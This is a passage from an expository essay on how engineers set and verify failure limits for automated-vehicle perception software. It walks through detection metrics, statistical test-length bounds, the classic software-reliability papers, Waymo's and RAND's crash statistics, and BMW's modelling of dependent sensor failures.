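Hawkins gives neither the permitted number of misses nor the calculation that leads to 95%, so this example uses invented numbers to test whether the requirement preserves the original meaning. Suppose the car meets 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one of them. If the model misses 5% of frames at random, the car will almost never miss a sign altogether, because at 50 km/h and ten frames a second the model processes about 58 frames of each sign in the last 80 metres. But if the misses all belong to the same few signs, such as those half hidden by hedges, the model can meet the requirement and still miss 5% of signs in every frame. The car would then miss ten signs per 1,000 miles, ten times the permitted number.

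Counting frames also gives most weight to the places where the car spends most time. A car that queues in front of a stop sign for two minutes collects 1,200 frames of a large, close sign. The model could miss the sign in all 58 frames of the approach, detect it in every frame from the queue, and score just over 95%. Requiring the model to detect each sign a certain number of times while the car can still stop comfortably would be closer to the original purpose.

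The model must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and rarely report a stop sign where there is none. Hawkins expresses the limit on false reports as a 99% probability per frame. If this means the model may report a non-existent sign in up to 1% of frames, it could do so every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if later software ignores isolated detections.

### One score for three requirements

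Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with one for the people training the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there. A detector gives each report a confidence score, and its users choose the threshold for accepting a report. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more of the real signs but also reports more false ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the average of precision over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, counting precision as zero at any level the detector never reaches. Mean average precision is normally the mean of this figure over several kinds of object, and in some versions also over several standards of accuracy in locating them.

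A detection counts as correct only if the detector's box around the sign overlaps the true box sufficiently. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset horizontally by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, for a score of 0.67.

Hawkins warns that developers who use a combined score need to understand how it reflects each of its parts, and that they must justify the value of 0.90 against all three requirements. That value would be hard to justify. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false reports, and never finds the other 10% at any threshold, has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the target but misses twice as many frames as the 95% requirement permits. Average precision also covers thresholds that the car will never use, while safety on the road depends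 on the threshold its engineers select.

The overlap test is no better at checking position. It is stricter than necessary for sideways errors, because a stop sign 75 centimetres wide that the detector places 1.2 metres to the side of its true position does not overlap the true box at all. But it can miss errors in distance. If the car judges distance from the size of the box, a box drawn 5% too small puts a sign that is 60 metres away more than 3 metres too far off, but still overlaps the true box with a score of 0.90. Hawkins asks developers to show that a box which fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. Safety instead requires that every sign placed more than 1.2 metres out of position fails the overlap test, which is not true for errors in distance.

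The requirement at least applies to stop signs alone, rather than to an average over all 43 classes of traffic sign in the example's images. A detector that scored 0.93 on the other 42 classes would average above 0.90 even if it never found a stop sign.

Mean average precision is useful for comparing models during development, and Hawkins does not rely on it alone to choose between models that pass. The developers also weigh how missing a sign would affect the car against how reporting one by mistake would affect it. Testers could also keep the three original requirements as separate pass marks, measured at the threshold the car will use, so they would not have to justify the combined score. But separate limits have to cover every dangerous error. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar object detection, points out that limiting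 only wrong detections leaves missed objects unlimited, although a miss can be more dangerous.

### The missing calculation

The BSI example supports the objection of Werling and colleagues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's risk has already been broken down. Hawkins starts from requirements already assigned to the component and attributes them to an analysis under the older standards. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify any further refinement of the requirements they receive, so it covers the step from 95% of frames to a mean average precision of 0.90, but the step from 1,000 miles to 95% of frames happens before it applies. BMW had to do this earlier breakdown for its own car. For one scenario, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, it turned an example budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour into a limit of five failures in ten million encounters.

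In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found the same gap in published safety cases. One template had a claim that the vehicle would stay within a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that the model would correctly identify traffic lights in 87% of images, but it didn't show how the model's accuracy affected the crash rate. They proposed a general method for connecting the two kinds of claim and tried it on a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h.

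In their example, a lidar detector processes ten frames a second and passes the results to a tracker, software that keeps a running record of nearby objects. The tracker drops the stopped vehicle from its record only after the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. Salay and colleagues calculated from physics and simulation that the car might be unable to avoid a collision if it then stopped braking for about half a second, or another five frames. For this to happen, the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times during an approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. If the miss rate per frame is known, the binomial formula gives the probability of 14 or more misses.

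The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues used upper confidence bounds of 6.7% and 11%, limits calculated to hold in about 99% of repeated tests. Their final estimate was at most one dangerous sequence of misses in about 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes are rare, and the detector missed a smaller share of vehicles in them, but they accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the estimate because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Collecting more crowded scenes might lower the estimate considerably without any change to the detector.

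Salay and colleagues' final figure for this hazard is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so this comes to about 0.008 collisions per hour, or one every 125 hours. The true rate should be lower, because they assumed that a stopped vehicle waits at every junction and that any 14 misses cause a collision. The per-frame figure is numerically close to the European Union's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, but comparing the two without converting the units would give an error of a factor of 36,000.

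Salay and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence is a problem here too. They consider the assumption appropriate for typical cars, but if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. Rain may disturb each measurement separately, whereas an awkwardly reflective car body disturbs all of them. They suggest using a different formula for each such condition, which requires engineers to recognise the conditions beforehand. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were of a kind the detector always misses, those vehicles alone would cause ten times as many dangerous sequences as the estimate allows.

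### Which misses cause collisions?

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) examined the effect of clustered misses directly. They connected a driving simulator to Apollo, an open-source automated driving system, and replaced Apollo's perception software with a program that deliberately introduced errors. In one experiment, the simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light while the program hid that vehicle for varying periods. They ran each combination of settings at least 30 times.

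More frequent detection prevented more collisions until the car detected the other vehicle about 75% of the time, after which further improvement made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each gap was short. Recall can be the same for many short gaps as for a few long ones.

Their experiments with pedestrians produced a different pattern. When a pedestrian walked across the road, moderate errors in the pedestrian's estimated position hardly affected safety. In another version of the test, the program reported the pedestrian correctly in every frame, so its detector would have had perfect recall, but it sometimes presented the same person as a new object. The car could not then estimate the pedestrian's speed. As the fault became more frequent, the car failed to predict where the person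 was going and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this failure to the March 2018 accident in which an experimental automated car killed a pedestrian.

Engineers therefore need to know what the rest of the vehicle does with a detection before they choose a metric. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups some errors in speed and distance with missed objects, because they too can make a dangerous situation look safe. Salay and colleagues count only the misses that matter for a particular hazard, so in their example a missed car in the next lane does not affect the score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) covers the quality of a detection, the time needed to make it and the object's relevance to a possible collision. But it combines these into a single score, so users again have to work out which errors a given score permits.

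Lowering a detector's error rate does not always make a car safer. In Piazzoni and colleagues' study, a simulated car failed when a pedestrian was standing in the middle of the road, even with perfect perception, because the fault was in the software that decided how to drive.

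## How much testing does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Pai's airport system is allowed to miss at most two no-entry signs in ten thousand. Testers can check this limit directly by driving up to signs and counting the misses, but they need to know how many signs are enough.

Suppose the system misses any given sign with probability p, and each approach to a sign is a separate trial. The probability of n approaches without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a clean record so long that a system at the limit would be unlikely to produce it by luck. If "unlikely" means a chance of at most 5%, they need

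(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. With p = 0.0002, the testers need about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign to state with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule applies to hours or kilometres if failures occur at a constant average rate.

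Allowing even one miss makes the test considerably longer. A system at the limit is expected to produce m = np misses, and its probability of producing at most one is about e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74. The testers therefore need about 23,700 approaches to allow one miss, and about 31,500 to allow two. They have to decide in advance how many misses to allow. If they plan for none, see one and then extend the test to 23,700 approaches, a system at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

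A test that allows no failures also rejects many systems that are safer than the limit requires. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails a tenth as often passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

Applied to the limits that aviation sets per flight hour, the rule gives:

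| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, to turn a limit on unintended braking in cars into a test distance. If a car is allowed to brake without cause at most once in 3.85 million kilometres, testers have to drive about 11.5 million kilometres without seeing it happen. A hundred test cars that each cover 50,000 kilometres a year would take a little over two years. If a car brakes without cause once during the test, the required distance rises to about 18 million kilometres.

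This is expensive but possible for a driver-assistance system. At higher levels of automation, the same derivation gives distances that no manufacturer can drive before release. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much test driving as current Level 2 systems. Manufacturers can afford that, but the distance is no longer derived from the risk the car is allowed to pose.

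### A billion hours of flight software

Two papers from 1993 explained why testing cannot establish the lowest limits. In Butler and Finelli, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA engineers considered a program that receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with a constant probability p. The probability that it fails within t hours is

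1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ.

Butler and Finelli then asked how long testers would have to wait for the first failure if the program met a limit of 10⁻⁹ on the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, the average wait is 1.14 million years. With ten copies it is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. They say the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

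Butler and Finelli examined whether developers can test for less time by also learning from the failures they find and correct. A reliability growth model does this by fitting a curve to the failure rates of a program's successive versions and extrapolating it to the latest one. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its developers removed the first bug, and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. On the fitted curve, each correction cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

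Even at this rate, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. By then the remaining bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data, and nobody could check that assumption.

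Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a military-style command and control system. The estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. This happens because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found early. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

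About a third of the faults that customers reported in nine IBM software products between 1975 and 1980 would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, infers from this that statistical testing finds only the faults behind two-thirds of a program's failures. That confuses the number of faults with the number of failures. In the first of the nine products, the rarest third of the faults account for less than 1% of the expected failures. These rare faults still matter when the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or when the fleet is large. With 10,000 copies in constant use, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running will appear about twice a year.

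### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also asked a question closer to the one that a regulator faces. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another t hours? They treated the unknown failure rate as a matter of belief and started from a position of ignorance, in which every rate is equally plausible. The answer is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

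A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 hours without failing, but only a 10% chance of completing another 9,000. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, testers would first have to observe the program running for a billion hours without one.

This approach agrees with the zero-failure bound. After 1,000 hours without a failure, both put the 95% limit at about one failure in 333 hours. An engineer who starts with more confidence in the system can end with more, but little of that confidence comes from the test. To expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, the engineer must have expected almost as many before the test began.

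The conclusion is about what testers can know before release. Developers can still build very reliable systems, and Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that some have proved extremely reliable in service. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour can also be reasonable even though nobody can test for it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail catastrophically.

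Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement to a level that tests can reach or giving up on measuring whether software meets it, and they disliked both. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, because nobody can show by experiment that such programs fail independently. Civil aviation gave up on measurement when it decided not to set failure probabilities for software. Littlewood and Strigini object that civil aviation still requires the low probability but certifies software by methods that cannot show the software achieves it.

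### Limits that testing can reach

Many safety limits are far less strict than one in a billion. Under British guidance for nuclear plants in the early 1990s, designers were not supposed to assume that safety-critical software had less than a one in 10,000 chance of failing each time it was needed. Designers who needed a lower overall risk had to add a separate safeguard. Littlewood calculates that demonstrating a limit of one in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands (occasions when the software is needed) without a failure, and that a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency.

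Software that acts only in emergencies is easier to test because testers can skip the years between emergencies and present one emergency after another. Butler and Finelli make the same point about any system with infrequent inputs. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't save time this way.

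Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that increased computing power lets testers verify lower limits on failure probability. It takes 4.61 million tests to show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most one in a million. Ashmore's team at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran 320 tests per second on each processor core while examining a control program already in service. At that speed, a 32-core computer would finish 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes.

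Some programs are small enough to test on every input. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has 2²⁷ possible inputs, or about 134 million. The same computer could test them all in less than four hours, so no statistics would be needed. A camera image has far too many possible values for this, so perception software still has to be tested on a sample.

Ashmore also gives a reason to measure how likely software is to fail, even where nobody requires it. Suppose an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The backup fails with a probability of one in 100 and the third part with a probability of one in 100,000. If analysts assume that the program practically never fails, they will spend their effort on the third part. But if the program fails one time in 100, and independently of the backup, both fail together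 one time in 10,000, which is ten times as often as the third part fails. An estimate of the program's failure probability within a factor of ten would be enough for analysts to direct their effort correctly.

The difficulty of testing learned perception falls between these cases. Testing the airport system on 15,000 approaches is realistic. Showing that a system meets BMW's limit of five failures in ten million encounters with a stopped vehicle would take six million encounters without a failure, which would require a very large fleet on real roads. Ashmore concedes that the method is barely plausible for software that runs continuously and has to meet a limit per hour, since it would need 4.61 million hours of testing instead of 4.61 million tests.

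### From RAND's estimates to Waymo's record

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND published the best-known estimates for automated cars. About 1.09 people died in American traffic per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

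Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer if the difference is small. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, and cites figures of the same order or higher from Volvo and the supplier Mobileye. The same hundred cars would need more than 200 years to drive 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 44. A count of 44 can easily be 11 too low or too high by chance, so the difference only starts to stand out at about this distance.

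The 2020 paper criticises all these estimates for using the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. If the cars had half the human death rate, the Gaussian calculation would require about 500 million miles, but the exact Poisson calculation would require about 1.1 billion.

Kalra and Paddock wrote when test fleets were tiny. Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?* reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 5.6 million kilometres, and that Paddock thought even 16 million would not support statistical conclusions. That is right for deaths, because a fleet that drove 16 million kilometres (10 million miles) without one could still have a true death rate 27 times that of human drivers.

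By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It finds that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, or 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. Multiplying these rates by the distance gives the approximate counts behind the percentages. For deaths, the table uses a range for human drivers, explained below.

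| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Smallest reduction consistent with the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 79% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 85% |
| Death | 3 to 5 | 2 | None |

The third column of numbers allows for chance in Waymo's counts at 95% confidence, but not for any error in the human figures. Chance is no longer a serious explanation for the difference in injuries. Waymo could show this without billions of miles because injury crashes are hundreds of times more common than deaths and the difference is 82% rather than 20%. With a difference that large, 2 million miles would probably have been enough.

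Errors in the human figures matter more. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries don't include this correction.

Others have checked parts of Waymo's record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

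### Two fatal crashes

Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo, none of which appears to have been the Waymo's fault. Two happened during the 271 million miles. The earliest was a January 2025 collision of several vehicles and an empty Waymo in San Francisco, the first fatal crash involving any fully driverless vehicle, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing car struck him, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. The third killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

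At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. The comparison is rough because that rate counts deaths, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the comparable figure for human drivers is higher, perhaps five. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have two or fewer fatal crashes about one time in eight if the figure is five, and about four times in ten if it is three.

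Two crashes are also too few to rule out a rate well above the human one. At 95% confidence, they are consistent with up to 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. If its true rate is half of the 1.09 that RAND used, it will need about 1.1 billion miles to show that its rate is below 1.09. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to March 2026. At that pace, it would reach 1.1 billion miles in about five more years, or sooner if its fleet grows.

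Waymo's cars appear to have caused no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance in RAND's first estimate. The zero-failure bound then limits the rate of fatal crashes they cause to about 1.1 per 100 million miles. This isn't a fair comparison with the human rate of 1.09, which includes deaths for which the driver was not to blame. Removing those deaths would lower the benchmark and lengthen the distance required.

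Waymo has also not yet driven enough to verify the European Union's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. That would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo has driven for about 13.6 million hours.

### Conditions behind the figures

All these calculations extrapolate from a record to future use, which is valid only if the system meets the same mix of inputs in use as it did in the record. Waymo's figures cover ordinary streets in five areas without appreciable snow. They exclude freeways, where the company has driven much less. The Arizona Daily Star reports that in May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Driving more miles in Phoenix would not extend the bound to a snowstorm in Chicago. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles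 Times that they are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

Testers must also notice the failures. If they recognise only half of them, n hours with no recorded failures support a limit of 6/n rather than 3/n. Ashmore's fast tests relied on a second program that computed the right answer for every input, and this checking took most of the computing time. For a pedestrian detector, the right answer usually has to come from a person or from better sensors.

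Even for crashes, the count depends on the definition. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches its car, as police statistics do for human drivers. It would exclude this crash both because nothing touched the Waymo and because the crash happened on a freeway.

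### What an update does to the record

The formulas also assume that the system stays the same. Developers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, and each fix produces a different program. Reliability growth models usually assume that the fix works, or average out the occasional bad one. Littlewood considers this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because a bad fix can make the program worse by any amount, and test results from before the fix contain no information about its effect. The cautious approach is to treat the fixed program as new and count only its failure-free running since the change.

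Suppose testers need 3,000 failure-free hours and see a failure after 2,500. If their plan allowed for one failure, they could leave the fault in place and finish after about 2,240 more hours. If they correct it, they have to start again and run for 3,000. Under this rule, the program with a known fault needs less further testing than the corrected one, although few engineers would knowingly release the faulty one.

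Starting from zero can also be too strict. If a programmer changes one isolated part of a conventional program, engineers may be able to show that the rest behaves as before and keep some of the old evidence. But retraining a neural network usually changes most of its internal values, so it may respond differently to images unrelated to the fault. Its developers then have much less reason to keep the old evidence.

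Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. Waymo says that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part for a statistical comparison, and that earlier research on features such as automatic braking also pooled different products. The pooled record therefore measures the service's past performance, weighted toward recent versions because they drove most of the miles. Waymo assesses the safety of a new version separately before releasing it.

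Testing a single software version reveals more about common outcomes than rare ones. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every month and drove 14 million miles with each version. Human drivers would have about 53 injury crashes over that distance, and a version as good as Waymo's present average would have about nine, so a serious deterioration would soon show. Human drivers would have only three crashes with a serious injury or death, so even a month with no such crashes would barely give 95% confidence that the version was better. Human drivers would cause about 0.15 deaths, so a version could be several times as deadly and still probably cause none that month.

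## Can a rare-failure claim be supported without testing the whole system for so long?

Verifying BMW's example limit for a partly blocked lane by direct testing would take six million encounters. Werling and colleagues assume a car meets this situation about once every 50 hours of driving, so the test would take 300 million hours. To support such a limit with less data, engineers have to assume something about how failures arise. They can test the parts of a system separately and calculate how often too many of them will fail at once. They can also extrapolate from less serious events that happen more often. With a language model, they can make failures artificially common, count them, and correct for the change.

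### Testing the parts instead of the whole

In BMW's example of a car that brakes when two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian, 1,000 encounters were enough to calculate a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers had recorded only whether the car stopped, without using their knowledge of its design, they would have needed about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

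Multiplying small probabilities reduces the amount of testing needed. Three equally good sensors could meet BMW's limit of five failures in ten million encounters with a partly blocked lane if each missed no more than one stopped vehicle in 2,450, because 3 × (1/2,450)² is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Testers can check a rate of one in 2,450 on a test track.

Multiplying is correct only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 happens in conditions that blind all three, such as dense spray from a lorry. The car then fails to brake in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, ten times the calculated rate. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of missing these conditions entirely. By the zero-failure bound, 1,000 encounters without a joint failure cannot rule out a joint failure rate of one in 333, about 270 times the calculated rate.

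Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Even a rare one can matter. A sensor in the example misses one pedestrian in 500 on average. If one in 200 of those misses affected all three sensors, the car's failure probability would double.

To show that two sensors miss the same pedestrian in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters, testers would need about 300,000 encounters without such a failure. The whole car fails whenever both sensors miss, so this is the same long test of the whole system that the calculation was meant to avoid.

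### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier and hoped to make very reliable software by having several teams write the same program separately, then taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. At one input per second, that gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without the assumption of independence, the probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100 per hour.

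The algebra explains why tests of the separate versions cannot narrow this range. The probability that the voting system fails is

P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 · P(all three fail).

If two parts of a system fail independently, engineers can measure each part's failure probability and multiply the two to get the probability that both fail. Otherwise, they have to estimate the probability of a joint failure directly, and it must be no larger than the failure probability they want to demonstrate for the whole system.

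Butler and Finelli also show how a long test can mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. If they then concluded that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment on the question in 1986. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. Two independent versions with that failure rate would fail together on about one input in two million. Knight and Leveson found far more joint failures than expected under independence, which they rejected at the 99% confidence level. Critics disputed the experiment's credibility, but other researchers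 confirmed its conclusion.

Program versions can fail together more often than their average failure rates imply, even if the programmers never copy from one another, because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Suppose every version handles 99% of inputs correctly and fails on 7% of the remaining 1%, which are the difficult ones. Each version's average failure rate is then 0.07%. Even if the versions fail independently on the difficult inputs, two of them fail together on about one input in 20,000, which is 100 times the rate you would get by multiplying their average failure rates.

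Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute the claim that programs fail independently, but they cannot establish it for very reliable programs. Researchers must observe joint failures to learn about them, so they have to use programs that fail fairly often. Applying the results to a flight-control system requires extrapolation.

Butler and Finelli do consider it reasonable to assume that physical failures are independent in computers that have separate housings and power supplies and are electrically isolated from one another, although nobody can prove this by testing. BMW's sensors fall somewhere between these computers and the 27 programs. Fog affects cameras, radars and lidars to different degrees, but a neural network interprets the data from each, and people decide what to include in its training data. If nobody thought to include a person pushing a wardrobe on a trolley, all three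 networks could fail to recognise such a person.

### How BMW models dependence

Werling and colleagues try to reduce common causes of failure through design and include the remaining ones in the calculation. In the system they describe, engineers train the networks for the three sensors on separate datasets, but some shared weaknesses remain. For example, radar and lidar software can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background.

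The engineers therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for every hazardous scenario. This removes the error in the example of the difficult 1% of inputs, if they know which inputs are difficult. For a stopped vehicle blocking part of the lane, they use only encounters with stopped vehicles. Because this scenario is rare on the road, they re-enact it on a test track, choosing speeds and positions in the proportions recorded by customers' cars.

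The engineers then look for other conditions that affect the sensors. Specialists list the candidates, and experiments show which ones matter. Werling and colleagues show how to design such experiments, using artificial data on four factors, including the car's speed and the other vehicle's angle. When they changed one factor at a time, they found no effect of the angle in 100 runs, because they had varied it only at low speed, where it makes no difference. When they tried all 16 combinations of high and low values, they found both the effect of the angle and its dependence on speed in 96 runs. The engineers also keep a weak influence in the model if it affects several sensors, because it could make them fail together.

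Dependence can also arise between parts of the car that do different jobs. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. An analyst who modelled the two as independent would underestimate the risk, because late detections and long stopping distances tend to occur on the same wet days.

The engineers represent these relationships in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly affects. Each arrow can have its own source of data. Typical speeds come from customers' cars, detection distances from track tests, and the risk of injury at a given impact speed from accident records.

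A computer then draws random values for all the variables and calculates, for each simulated encounter, when each sensor detects the obstacle, when two of them agree, how fast the car is going if it hits the obstacle, and how likely a serious injury is. In a worked example with 100,000 simulated encounters, the probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, this comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The example allows a total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour across all scenarios, which is its figure for human drivers, so the risk from this one scenario is about seven times the total allowed.

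The engineers decide what to change using sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the result. In the example, the car's speed accounts for most of the risk, and more accurate braking control would hardly help. A lower top speed would make the system much less useful, and removing the filter that delays detection would cause more false braking. The engineers then notice in the fleet data that vehicles block the lane when traffic in the next lane is congested. They limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, which brings the risk within the allowance.

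The simulation's result has a margin of error of about 20% either way, which covers only the randomness of drawing 100,000 samples. Simulating ten million encounters would make the margin much smaller but would not reveal a common cause that nobody had put into the model. The calculation also still assumes that complete sensor failures are independent when no known condition explains them. Reliability engineers have formulas for dependent failures, but Werling and colleagues point out that the strength of the dependence is difficult to estimate from failures that hardly ever happen.

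BMW therefore continues to check the assumptions after release. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock, examining every case in which a car brings itself to a controlled stop because it can't continue safely. If cases cluster on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there. Regulators approved the system based on this framework, and Werling and colleagues report that it is performing within expectations. But their examples use invented numbers, so outsiders can check the method but not the actual car's safety.

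Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten road tests. They concluded that several approaches were promising, but that each had missing steps or other substantial weaknesses, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A car that almost never crashes may still have many close calls. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a data set, can be used to estimate from those close calls how often the car will crash. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records, and road-safety researchers have applied it to close calls between road users.

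One common measure of a close call is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Suppose a test fleet drives 10,000 hours and records how often this time falls below certain values:

| Time to collision | Events in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Below 2.0 seconds | 1,000 |
| Below 1.5 seconds | 100 |
| Below 1.0 second | 10 |
| Below 0.5 seconds | 1 (extrapolated) |
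| 0 seconds, a collision | 0.1 (extrapolated) |

The number of events falls tenfold with every half-second. If the pattern continues, the fleet will have one collision per 100,000 hours. To support that rate by driving without a collision, testers would need 300,000 hours, or 30 times as many.

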